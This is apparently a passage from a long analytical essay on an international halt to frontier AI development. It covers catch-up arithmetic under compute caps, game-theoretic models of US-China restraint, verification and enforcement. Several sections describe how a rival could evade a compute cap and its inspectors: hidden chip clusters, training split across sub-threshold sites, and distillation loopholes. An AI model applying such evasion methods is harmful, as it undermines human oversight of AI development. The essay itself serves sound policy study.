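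The most controversial part is a ban on research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because they count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and think a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. The ban has some precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

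Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think a cap on computing power would fail without it. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A single discovery can also bring roughly two years' progress at once. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If someone found a way to build advanced AI with far less compute than current methods use, counting chips would no longer help much. The other threats they list are countries that stay outside the agreement and secret projects by states inside it.

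In November 2025 they believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. One of their reasons is weaker now. They wanted governments to act before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of AI research, because once one existed, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as stop people from training new ones. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously that capable.

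By November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that research at Anthropic was speeding up and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is under half because the company also gave its researchers more compute. But even a smaller share means people can use existing models to weaken a cap. An agreement signed now would need the harder kind of monitoring, which Scher and colleagues say might prove impossible.

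### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose that the best model in the world took C FLOP to train, and that a halt then stops anyone from training a better one. If the compute needed for the same capability halves every h months, then after t months it takes only C × 2^(−t/h). Someone who can gather a fraction f of the original compute can match the model once the requirement has fallen to fC. That happens after

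t = h × log₂(1/f) months.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated h from past language models, with a median of 8.4 months and a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If h is 8 months, someone with 10% of the frontier's compute catches up in about 27 months, and someone with 1% in about 53. Each further halving of a rival's compute delays the rival by only another eight months, so finding more of the hidden chips helps less than one might expect.

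The same arithmetic implies that the draft agreement would weaken over time. If the compute requirement falls by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins will take 10²² a little over four years later. Training a model that was once illegal to train would then take only a week on $500,000 worth of unmonitored chips.

The formula's assumptions can also mislead, including the value chosen for f. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of publications by a research group that tracks AI, puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest. With f = 7%, catching up takes about 31 months. But Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two figures may be compatible, because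 catching up depends on the compute that went into the best model, which may be much less than the largest data centre could supply, and Chinese developers can use several sites and learn from American models.

A rival with fewer chips can also finish sooner by starting earlier and training for longer. Let h be the number of months in which better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a given model. If h is 8 and the original model took three months to train, a rival with 1% of the chips who also trains for three months will finish after about 56 months. If it starts earlier and trains for nearly a year, it will finish after about 49. The training time that gives the earliest finish is h/ln 2, or about 11.5 months in this case.

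If people stopped while the best model was still safe, however, a rival that caught up would have built only another safe model, not a superintelligence. Suppose a dangerous system would need k times the compute of the frontier model with today's methods. The time a rival needs to build one is then h × log₂(k/f). If k is 100, a rival with 1% of the original developer's compute needs almost nine years, and one with equal compute needs four and a half. Nobody knows k, but it may be close to 1 for harms short of a full loss of control if unreleased models are already as hard to control as Mills's sources told her.

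### How fast do methods improve?

Newer work casts doubt on whether there is a single rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and measured how well each combination did on ten fairly easy tests. Better data gave the same performance with 12 times less compute, and better models with 3.7 times less. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or by half every 13 months.

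Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't show.

Better algorithms appear to save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 in ten years, less than the improvement in hardware over that time. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it reports that the switch from an older design to the transformer by itself reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. This suggests that a cap would weaken more slowly if it allowed only tiny models, but the draft agreement allows training up to 10²² FLOP, where the gains have been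 large. The same paper finds that progress comes in rare jumps separated by long periods of small refinements, so a regime might look stable for years and then weaken suddenly.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI could improve its own software at a runaway pace on a fixed stock of chips, which is close to the situation in a halt that leaves research legal. Some methods help more as training runs get larger, so estimates from a period when compute was growing exaggerate what the same research would achieve at constant compute. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare models that are only months apart. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, an apparent gain of about threefold is really two-and-a-half-fold. He also mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies.

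| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | 10% of the compute catches up in | 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour that Davidson mentions | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 4.5 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| Ho and colleagues, median (rounded) | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Patel and Han | 13 months | 44 months | 87 months |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14.3 months | 48 months | 95 months |
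| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tiny models | 28 months | 92 months | 184 months |

The last row describes models far too small to matter here. The other rows still differ by a factor of four, so nobody designing a cap today can know whether a rival with 1% of the frontier's compute is two years behind or eight.

### Falling prices and falling loss

A more recent estimate suggests even faster progress. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If that fall came entirely from better algorithms, the compute needed would halve every 3.2 months, and a rival with 1% of the compute would catch up in under two years.

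But this is the cost of using a model that somebody has already trained. It falls when chips get cheaper, when companies cut their prices, or when a developer uses a large model to produce a small one that does the same job. None of these means that someone with few chips could have trained the original model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost falls five- to tenfold a year and attributes this to market forces, hardware and algorithms together. It also cites earlier work in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, so the figure depends heavily on the test.

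The other figure concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

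It doesn't follow that h has become seven times shorter. To convert a fall in loss into a saving of compute, we need to know how much extra compute the old methods would have needed for the same fall. The newer models may also have had more chips and data, which would lower loss without any new ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also worries that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces and may not have corrected for this. He reports that Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend in the graph is a measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

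Loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap that counted only pretraining would have missed it, but the draft agreement counts both stages.

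### What slows the erosion

A halt also slows the research that weakens it. New training methods have to be tested on chips, and most ideas fail. Tadepalli uses a simple model, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a cap removes 90% of the compute for experiments and the same people keep working, progress slows to about 35% of its former speed. The compute needed to reach a given capability then halves every 22.5 months instead of every 8, and a rival with 1% of the frontier's compute needs 12.5 years to catch up instead of 4.5. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours regulations that restrict compute for research.

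However, AI can supply research labour. In the same model, a tenfold increase in labour more than cancels a tenfold cut in compute, reducing the 12.5 years to three and a half. The model roughly fits how companies work today and may break down after such large changes. AIs that do research also need chips to run on, so inspectors could limit them too. But inspectors would then have to control what existing models do, and here too an agreement signed in 2026 would be harder to enforce than one signed in 2025.

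Governments can also tighten the cap as computing requirements fall. If requirements fall to a third of their previous level each year, governments can cut the limits at the same rate. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, subject to approval within 30 days. Tightening works well for large data centres but less well for small groups of chips, because the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to monitor personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt whether anyone could do that, and think it would be wrong to try.

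Another option is to limit results instead of compute. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on levels of loss they won't go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit doesn't need tightening when pretraining methods improve, since a better method lowers the loss and brings the developer to the limit sooner. In reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own losses and described some drawbacks. One, according to Lorica, is that companies would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

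Finally, chips wear out or become obsolete, typically within a few years. Suppose that a rival can't replace its hidden chips and loses half of them every w months. It then catches up after

t = log₂(1/f) / (1/h − 1/w) months.

With h = 8 and w = 48, a rival with 1% of the compute needs 64 months to catch up, compared with 53 if its chips didn't wear out. If progress in methods has already slowed so that h is 22.5, the same rate of wear increases the time from 12.5 years to more than 23. If chips wear out faster than methods improve, the rival never catches up. So wear adds little delay under a cap that leaves research alone, but much more under one that also restricts research.

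### Copying, hidden chips and scattered training

The formula assumes that a rival has to train its model from scratch. In distillation, a developer instead trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs. Learning from these worked answers can take much less compute than training the stronger model did. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Distillation may partly explain why the gap was so small, though the developers of such models often have their own large data centres.

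Copying from a stronger model, known as distillation, mostly brings a rival up to that model's level. If the frontier is frozen at a safe point, distillation alone shouldn't take anyone far past it. Distillation is a bigger problem if the frontier is already dangerous, or if the copy is good enough to help with further research. The draft agreement would catch some cases, because inspectors examine the data for any training run above 10²² FLOP. But it defines a training run as only the calculations that adjust a model's parameters, so the compute the stronger model uses to write answers doesn't seem to count towards the limit. Companies can also make copying harder by restricting who may use their best models.

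Hidden chips are more dangerous than their share of the world's total suggests. On the same assumptions under which 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, a secret cluster of 1,000 could do it in 12 days, and 1,000 is about the size at which Scher and colleagues become unsure that inspectors would find it. A growing smuggling network is worse still. A rival that starts with 1% of the frontier's compute catches up in 53 months if its number of chips stays fixed, but in 32 months if it doubles them every year. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want inspectors to follow each chip from the factory and reject plans that track only new chips.

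A rival could also split its chips into clusters too small to need registration. A hundred sites with 15 H100s each would have 1,500 chips in total, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days if they worked together as well as a single cluster. They would be slower because training requires fast connections, but even if the distance between sites wasted 90% of their work, the run would take less than three months. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are, but it would be hard to detect. Better methods for training across scattered sites would make such a run faster, so the ban on research names them specifically.

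### When a cap ends

If research continues during a halt and the halt then breaks down, the first developer to use the improved methods at full scale gets all the accumulated gains at once. After five years with h = 8, the same chips would do the work of about 180 times as many. If the halt had slowed research so that h was 22.5, the figure would be about six. The longer a regime caps compute but leaves research alone, the larger the jump may be when it ends.

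Methods that work better at large scale would add to this. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. During a halt, it would look like a minor improvement, and nobody would see its full effect until someone broke the cap. So the dependence on scale that slows the weakening of a cap could also make the cap fail more suddenly.

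OpenAI's recent history may offer a small example. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept improving their methods. On this account, loss fell sharply in 2026 when the company solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. The commenter offers this only as a default explanation that alternatives should have to improve on. The example would also involve only one company, which never stopped trying to scale, and a worldwide halt might have different effects.

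The stock of chips matters as much as the algorithms. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to two million H100s. If they could all work on one task, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten minutes. A country that kept such chips to run permitted services could switch them to training as soon as it left the agreement. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the coalition limit yearly chip production. They also consider destroying existing chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. This would make the halt more durable, but they decide against it because people would lose the use of the AI they already have.

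In Carlsmith's terms, the collapse of a halt suddenly raises the capability frontier, while the safety range extends only as far as safety research has taken it. The new frontier may still fall within that range if researchers have used the time well. If they have made little progress, people could be in more danger than when the halt began, because they would have less warning between one generation of AI and the next.

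### How long a cap could last

Scher and colleagues give the clearest published estimates of how much time a halt would gain. They expect about six months if the United States halts alone, and perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both halt without worldwide enforcement. These are estimates of how soon someone else would reach the current frontier, and superintelligence might take longer. They want a full agreement to be able to last decades if necessary. They think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might also not be enough, and they admit that keeping the agreement in force as long as needed "may not be practical".

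Calculating how long rivals would take to catch up gives similar results. If rivals have 1% to 10% of the frontier's compute, a fixed cap that doesn't slow research lasts about two to four and a half years at the median rate, and one to eight years across the published estimates and rumours. If the halt also removes 90% of the compute for experiments and AI doesn't replace the lost research, the cap lasts roughly 6 to 12 years, or 12 to 23 if rivals can't replace their chips. Using AI for research could reduce that to two to four years.

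A cap on compute could probably provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants if it applied to most of the world's large chip clusters. The many years that Lifland thinks necessary would also require limits on research, including research by AI. A halt of several decades would require research on better methods to nearly stop worldwide, and no published estimate shows that inspectors could achieve that.

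## Keeping rival states inside a halt

A cap on compute lasts only as long as the governments behind it want to keep it, so each member has to keep judging that staying in the halt is better than leaving.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Many people describe the AI race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather slow down together than race together, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race. The stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, though each could catch a hare alone. Each hunter goes after the stag if they expect help and a hare otherwise, so cooperating and hunting alone can each last.

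Carlsmith argues that AI may be more like a stag hunt, because a state that could win the race may not want to if the winner is likely to die too. In his invented example, a state sees a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence and its rival doesn't, a 60% chance if the rival builds it first, and an eventual 10% chance if neither rushes.

The table turns these risks into payoffs by scoring extinction as 0 and the state's own dominance as 1. A world that the rival dominates is worth v, and a shared order that nobody dominates is worth s. Carlsmith assumes only that s lies between v and 1. The table uses v = 0.2 and s = 0.6, halfway between v and 1, and assumes that if both states rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

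| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side holds back** | 0.9 × s = 0.54 | 0.4 × v = 0.08 |
| **Own side rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 × v = 0.29 |

If the rival rushes, it is better to rush too. If the rival holds back, it is slightly better to hold back. Racing and restraint are therefore both stable, as in a stag hunt, and restraint is better for everyone. In general, mutual restraint is stable if

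0.9 × s > 0.5, so s > 0.56 approximately.

The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma below that value. With s = 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 0.45, which is more than racing together but less than racing alone. If s is below about 0.32, a state prefers the race to the agreement.

Whether a government should cheat depends partly on its opinion of its rival. If it thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, then v = 0, a halfway order is worth only 0.5, and the government should cheat. On the other hand, two racing projects might be more dangerous than one. If each could cause extinction independently, both racing would leave only a 20% chance of survival, and a state with v above one-third should hold back even against a racing rival. Carlsmith mentions cases like this, where mutual restraint can be the only stable outcome.

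The calculation treats each state as a single decision-maker that cares only about the average outcome, chooses once, and can rush without its rival noticing. The last assumption is too pessimistic if inspections work. If there is an even chance that the rival notices in time to join the race, cheating is worth about 0.40 instead of 0.50, and s only has to exceed 0.44. Inspections can therefore keep states in a bargain they would otherwise break.

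### Trust, disappointment and doubt

Even a state that prefers mutual restraint has to be fairly confident that its rival is holding back, since holding back alone is the worst choice in the table. If p is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is better when

p > 0.21/(0.9s − 0.29).

To stay in a halt, a state must also believe that rushing is dangerous. Suppose it thinks mutual restraint would remove the whole risk and is certain that its rival is holding back. It then compares s with 1 − y, where y is the chance of extinction it expects if it rushes alone, and stays in the halt only if y is above 1 − s.

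| Value of the shared order | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back | Risk the state must see in rushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 84% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 10% |

A better shared order makes up for a lack of trust and a lack of fear. Pessimism about a rival can also be self-fulfilling. If American officials announce that China will never slow down, Chinese officials have more reason to expect an American rush, and their best reply is to rush too.

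A state may value the shared order less over time, because much of that value comes from what people expect to gain once it is safe to go further. Suppose a government values a future in which the halt ends well at 0.8, and permanent life without advanced AI at 0.4. If it thinks the two are equally likely, s is 0.6 and it stays. After ten years with no new medicines, no progress on safety and no date for ending the halt, it may put the chance of a good ending at only a third. Then s is about 0.53, and the government should leave, even if its rival has kept every promise.

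Successful safety research can also weaken the halt. If research during the halt cuts the risk of rushing alone from 50% to 20%, and the risk under mutual restraint from 10% to 2%, rushing alone is worth 0.8 and a state stays only if s is above 0.82. As building superintelligence becomes safer, the temptation to build it first grows, unless the members have agreed how to go ahead together.

In the model, two governments will race if just one of them thinks the danger is imaginary. That government values dominance at 1 and a shared order at less than 1, so it rushes whatever its rival does. The rival can foresee this and should rush too, because the table gives it 0.29 for rushing and 0.08 for holding back.

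A state that doubts the danger of losing control might still sign an agreement if it expected to lose the race. With no risk of extinction, an 80% chance of winning makes the race worth 0.84, and a 20% chance makes it worth 0.36. A shared order worth 0.6 would attract only the likely loser. Carlsmith similarly suggests that such states might join a halt to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. But a state that joined for this reason would have no reason of its own to keep the agreement if it found a way to win, so the others would have to rely on inspections and threats.

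### Where American and Chinese talks stand

Public statements from Washington and Beijing don't suggest that either government puts the risk anywhere near 40%. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the American lead in the AI talks, rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark and urges the administration to test whether China would agree to slow down. Bessent reasons like a hunter in a stag hunt who goes after the hare because he expects the other hunter to do so.

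Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed to what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. China said the two countries could continue talking and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) noted that both leaders had rebuffed recent calls from inside the American technology industry to slow AI development.

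The dialogue has a modest agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The two sides also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

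Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The promise may also be one of the hardest to check. The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* finds severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

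Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of this is a halt or a negotiation towards one, but the exchange on testing could still matter. A halt depends on both governments seeing a serious danger, and shared test results are one of the few things that might persuade them. The think tank IFP wants the dialogue also to produce joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare for verifying an agreement.

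### Secret research

If the two governments did sign, each could be fairly sure that the other wasn't building huge data centres, but much less sure that it had no secret team looking for better training methods. Carlsmith thinks a government that is serious about a ban can enforce it reasonably well on its own territory, as governments already do with some dangerous biology. It is much harder to verify that a rival government isn't breaking the ban itself.

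In a footnote, he explains why this could undermine a halt even among states that all fear extinction. Each might want everyone to stop the research but continue its own because it expects the others to continue in secret. Research on methods is also a tempting way to cheat because it doesn't carry the 50% risk in the table; nobody dies until somebody uses the methods to build something dangerous. It is a cheap way to prepare for a collapse of the agreement, so each side wants to do it whatever the other does. Preparing to build superintelligence can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma even when building it is a stag hunt.

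Governments have faced this problem before, with biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention along with Britain and the Soviet Union. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

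The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year but had no way to force an inspection. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

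Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had ended their biological weapons programme. If that view was typical, the Soviet programme was partly a response to imagined American cheating. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and also removed one of the reasons for it.

The comparison with biological weapons fits AI research better than AI training. A laboratory can use much the same equipment to work on vaccines and weapons, and a small team can use the same computers to work on ordinary software and forbidden training methods. A large training run is harder to hide. The stakes also differ. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, whereas a state that believed secret AI research could give its rival lasting dominance would accept much less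 doubt about that rival's compliance.

Some researchers think people can do much of the checking. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that, under a deal with China, both countries give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. They are replying to sceptics who say such a deal needs futuristic, cheat-proof technology. This access would make it hard for a leading company to cheat, and a government that wanted a secret project would have to staff it without anyone noticing who had left the companies. Audits wouldn't reveal a military laboratory that had never depended on those companies, and auditors with that much access could take secrets back to their own countries.

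### Elections, holdouts and shrinking leads

A government that keeps its commitments can be replaced by one that doesn't want to keep them. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, three years after agreeing to it, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its nuclear commitments. Verification worked, but a new president thought the deal was bad. A halt on AI would face the same danger in every important member, and a country that expects a partner's next government to pull out has a reason to prepare for it.

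Carlsmith doubts that every country would sign voluntarily and gives North Korea as an example. A small holdout matters little at first because it has few chips, but it needs fewer as AI methods improve. He assumes that a halt needs at least one of the United States and China, and that the key question is whether both sign willingly or a coalition built around one has to pressure the other.

A shrinking lead may be the most serious problem, because a halt either keeps the follower behind or lets it catch up and erase the leader's advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

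Suppose that, in the earlier model, the shared order gives one state a fraction a of the available influence and the other state the rest. With v = 0.2, the order is worth 0.2 + 0.8a to the first state and 0.2 + 0.8(1 − a) to the second. Both values must be above 0.56 for the halt to hold, so a must be between about 44% and 56%. With an even chance of catching a cheat in time, the range widens to between 30% and 70%. The model therefore suggests that, without good inspections, a halt would hold only between states with nearly equal influence, and a deal that locked in a large American lead would give China a reason to cheat.

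In a 2024 proposal that Carlsmith quotes, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, because China would then have no better option. That might be enough to get China to sign. In the model, a state certain to lose the race expects only 0.08 from it, so almost any agreement is an improvement. But the same state could get 0.50 by cheating successfully, so a weak partner that signs for lack of alternatives may leave once a better option appears.

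Suspicion about motives makes this worse. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) describes Chinese experts who see both American calls to slow down and American calls to press on as ways to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and tagged the story with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, so this is better evidence of official messaging than of what Chinese leaders privately think. Still, a slowdown proposal that arrives alongside new chip restrictions is easy to read as containment.

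### Enforcement by sabotage

If governments can't trust each other's promises, they might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will try to stop a rival from gaining dominance through AI. They could spy on its project, sabotage it covertly, attack it with malware or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The three call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear which steps would provoke which response, and to build data centres far from cities.

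The idea doesn't require anyone to sign anything, which Carlsmith counts strongly in its favour. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, since it works only as long as nobody develops a good defence against sabotage. A state could put its computers underground, spread them out or protect them with better cybersecurity, and advanced AI might help with all three.

The threat of sabotage also depends on detecting a rival's progress. A state can see a giant data centre, but it might learn of a breakthrough in training methods too late, or imagine one that never happened. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because the destruction of a city is obvious to everyone. Sabotage has to come before the disaster, so a state must act on its judgement of how close the rival is.

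A state that took the risk of extinction seriously might be alarmingly willing to attack. In the worked example, joining a rival's race is worth 0.29 and a restored halt is worth 0.54. If sabotage would restore the halt unless it started a war as bad as extinction, attacking would be better than joining the race as long as the chance of such a war was below 46%. No sane government would calculate quite like this, but the example suggests that threats work best on the people with the most reason to carry them out, and that a misjudgement could be catastrophic.

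Experts disagree about how likely states are to start a preventive war over AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of opinion and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. If Burdette's group is right, the world is safer from war, but the threat of sabotage is also less able to keep states inside a halt.

Threats could play a smaller part, as a backstop to an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that members might deliberately build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. If one member expelled the inspectors, the others could destroy its data centres before they were used to train dangerous AI. This only helps against computers the members have declared, and each government would have to accept that foreign powers could destroy some of its most valuable property at short notice.

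### Promising not to use an advantage

A state may race or attack because it fears what a rival would do with superintelligence, so another approach is to reduce that fear. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that would let it do so easily. They call this "restraint", but the United States could follow their advice without halting or slowing its AI development.

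They draw on research into how states make promises that others believe. One method is for a government to ensure that it would suffer for breaking its promise, for example by making it publicly so that voters and allies would be angry if it did. They identify two difficulties. An aggressive government could behave well until it had overwhelming power and then break its promise, because the prize would be worth far more than its reputation. A government that makes its promise sincerely may change its mind, or lose an election, before the time comes to keep it. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

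In the hardest case, where everyone knows that only the United States will get these powers, they conclude that making a believable promise is difficult, though many policies combined with technical breakthroughs might be enough. The options they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide a model's behaviour, and technical measures that would prevent the United States from carrying out the threat.

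They are more optimistic about realistic cases. A rival won't be sure that AI can give anyone such dominance, or that the United States will get it and use it to destroy other countries, so modest reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. The promise may also only have to last until the rival catches up or finds some other protection.

For a halt, this reassurance would raise v, the value of a world that the rival dominates. In the halfway example, raising v from 0.2 to 0.4 raises s from 0.6 to 0.7, and the confidence a state needs in its rival falls from 84% to about 57%. Patell and Guest also point out that governments may not distinguish between a rival state and its companies. They cite Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers treated the victories of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the best human Go players as a sign of American state power. A government that wants to reassure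 its rivals may therefore have to answer for companies it doesn't control.

### The power that enforcement needs

A state can slow down alone, using its lead for safety work, without having to control other states, but only for as long as its lead lasts. A lasting international halt needs somebody who can find and stop violators everywhere, and people could misuse that power.

Inside a country, the regulator and the developer can be separate. Carlsmith compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Separation is harder between rival countries, because each side would suspect the inspectors of working for the other. He thinks this creates pressure either to merge the work into one international project or to let one country become strong enough to police the rest. Either way, whoever decides what AI the world may build could also end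 up owning the most powerful AI. This is one of his central worries about restraint, and it applies even if the dominant country is a democracy.

Surveillance adds to the danger. A government can count chips without learning much about its citizens, but to find secret research it would have to know what programmers are working on and whom they talk to. The same surveillance would be very useful for finding dissidents. Carlsmith expects a halt to need more intrusive powers than existing arms control, since it has to be strict enough to overcome huge commercial and military incentives.

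A halt could also help authoritarian governments, since a democracy might obey rules that such a rival ignored, or give up a lead that the rival used the halt to close. Carlsmith thinks many people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. An authoritarian state with a permanent military and economic advantage would be a disaster people might never be able to reverse, and he doesn't think anyone can safely ignore that risk in order to avoid extinction.

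Supporters of a halt can reply that an unrestrained race also concentrates power. The winner could be a single company or government with a large AI workforce and no rival strong enough to restrain it. A halt would give legislatures, courts and other countries more time to prepare. This seems a strong reply to anyone who thinks the present course keeps power free and decentralised. It is a weaker defence of a long halt. Carlsmith observes that the distribution of power could easily get worse during a pause, while technical knowledge about safety is unlikely to. For example, an official who runs the inspectorate for twenty years may become harder to remove each year.

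Carlsmith lists some safeguards. The members could divide oversight among several independent bodies, require them to publish what they do, and add sunset clauses, so that the powers expire unless the members renew them. Each would have a drawback. The owner of a suspicious site might finish the work while the independent bodies disagreed about whether it broke the rules, and publishing inspection methods would help cheats as well as citizens.

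Sunset clauses conflict most directly with permanence. A disappointed state can use the renewal date to leave without breaking its word. If members had to renew every five years, and each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the halt would have about a 59% chance of surviving five renewals and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Making the powers permanent would remove the renewal dates, but also the easiest peaceful way to take the powers back.

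## Sharing benefits in return for restraint

Members are more likely to renew a halt if they would lose something valuable by leaving. In the earlier model, a payment makes the shared order worth more, so a state needs less trust in its rivals to stay. Governments have tried this with nuclear technology, offering reactors, fuel and training to countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear bargain

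In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. His "Atoms for Peace" speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has both promoted civil nuclear technology and inspected it.

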